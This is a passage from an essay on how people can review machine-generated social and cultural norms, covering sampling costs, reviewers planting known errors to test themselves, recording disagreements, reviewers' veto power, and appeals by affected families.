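Sending only doubtful cases to people, as SAGE does, would reduce the time spent on review. If the same share of NormSage's norms were referred, reviewers would read about 5,900 of them, which would take 195 hours instead of 683. But the model's precision was 94.1%, which suggests that experts would have rejected about 6% of the rules it approved. At that rate, around 860 bad norms would pass unread. The real number could be higher, because a business guideline is easier to check than a claim about a culture, and a model may be most confident about the stereotypes most common in its training data.

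SAGE uses the rules that people approve without edits to calibrate the model's later scoring, so that people have less to review over time. This works if reviewers read carefully, but if they approve rules because the machine wrote them, the calibration treats the model's mistakes as correct, and fewer of its later mistakes reach a person.

Reviewing a random sample avoids relying on the model's confidence. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) sampled 50 machine-written rules for telling similar product categories apart. All three judged each rule independently, and they accepted 87.3% on average. Outside reviewers might have been stricter, since the three were judging their own system's output. They recommend that domain experts approve such rules before any high-stakes use.

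For NormSage, a random sample of 400 norms would take one reviewer about 13 hours and would estimate the share that the reviewer considers wrong to within about five percentage points. That is enough to decide whether the collection is fit for a purpose, but a sample is a poor way to find rare and dangerous entries. Suppose 20 of the 20,500 norms would endanger someone who followed them. The chance that a sample of 400 contains at least one is

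1 − (1 − 400/20,500)²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The reviewer would see none of them two times out of three. It would make sense to combine a random sample with a full reading of the norms on the riskiest topics, such as violence, medicine and the treatment of women and minorities. Reading all 1,250 norms that NormSage ties to a particular culture would take one person about 42 hours, or little more than a working week.

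Reviewers also need testing. The researchers in the SLEEC study planted errors themselves, so they knew how many the experts had missed. A company could similarly mix 50 norms it knows to be false into the list and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve 30, the company learns before anyone relies on the list that its review doesn't work. However, this tests only for errors the company can already recognise. It can't plant a norm known to be unfair if people disagree about what is fair.

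The record should preserve disagreements between reviewers. To test GPT-3's ability to judge correctness, Fung and colleagues used only norms on which at least three annotators had agreed about the label. That is sensible for an answer key, but a catalogue that applied the same rule would lose many of its contested norms, which are the ones users most need a warning about. GenEth is useful for recording a dispute because it shows whether two ethicists see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. Two reviewers who disagree about how much a second offer embarrasses a guest could ask some guests, but asking may not settle whether embarrassment matters more than hunger.

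A written objection achieves little if the company can ignore it. Reviewers need the power to stop a norm from being used, at least until somebody with authority over the product answers the objection in writing and takes responsibility for going ahead. The METHAD team could retrain the program when it favoured treating people against their will, but an outside consultant who noticed the same error a day before launch might only have been able to mention it in a report. To find out whether reviewers have this power, one could ask the company how many norms they rejected last year and how many of those it used anyway.

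Even powerful reviewers never meet most of the people a norm will affect. Meier and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can override an algorithm's decisions or appeal against them. An appeal can bring in facts that no reviewer had. The daughter at work, for example, knows that her brother lives nearby and has agreed to take the calls. Appeals also don't require anyone to read 20,500 norms in advance, because people appeal when a norm has caused trouble.

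But people can appeal only after the harm, and only if they know there is something to appeal. If the home's software rings the daughter three times in one morning, she may blame a thoughtless nurse. The home would have to tell her that the software rang her first because it follows a norm that daughters provide the care, and give her the name of someone who can change that. That person should then correct the norm for every family, not just move her brother to the top of one list.
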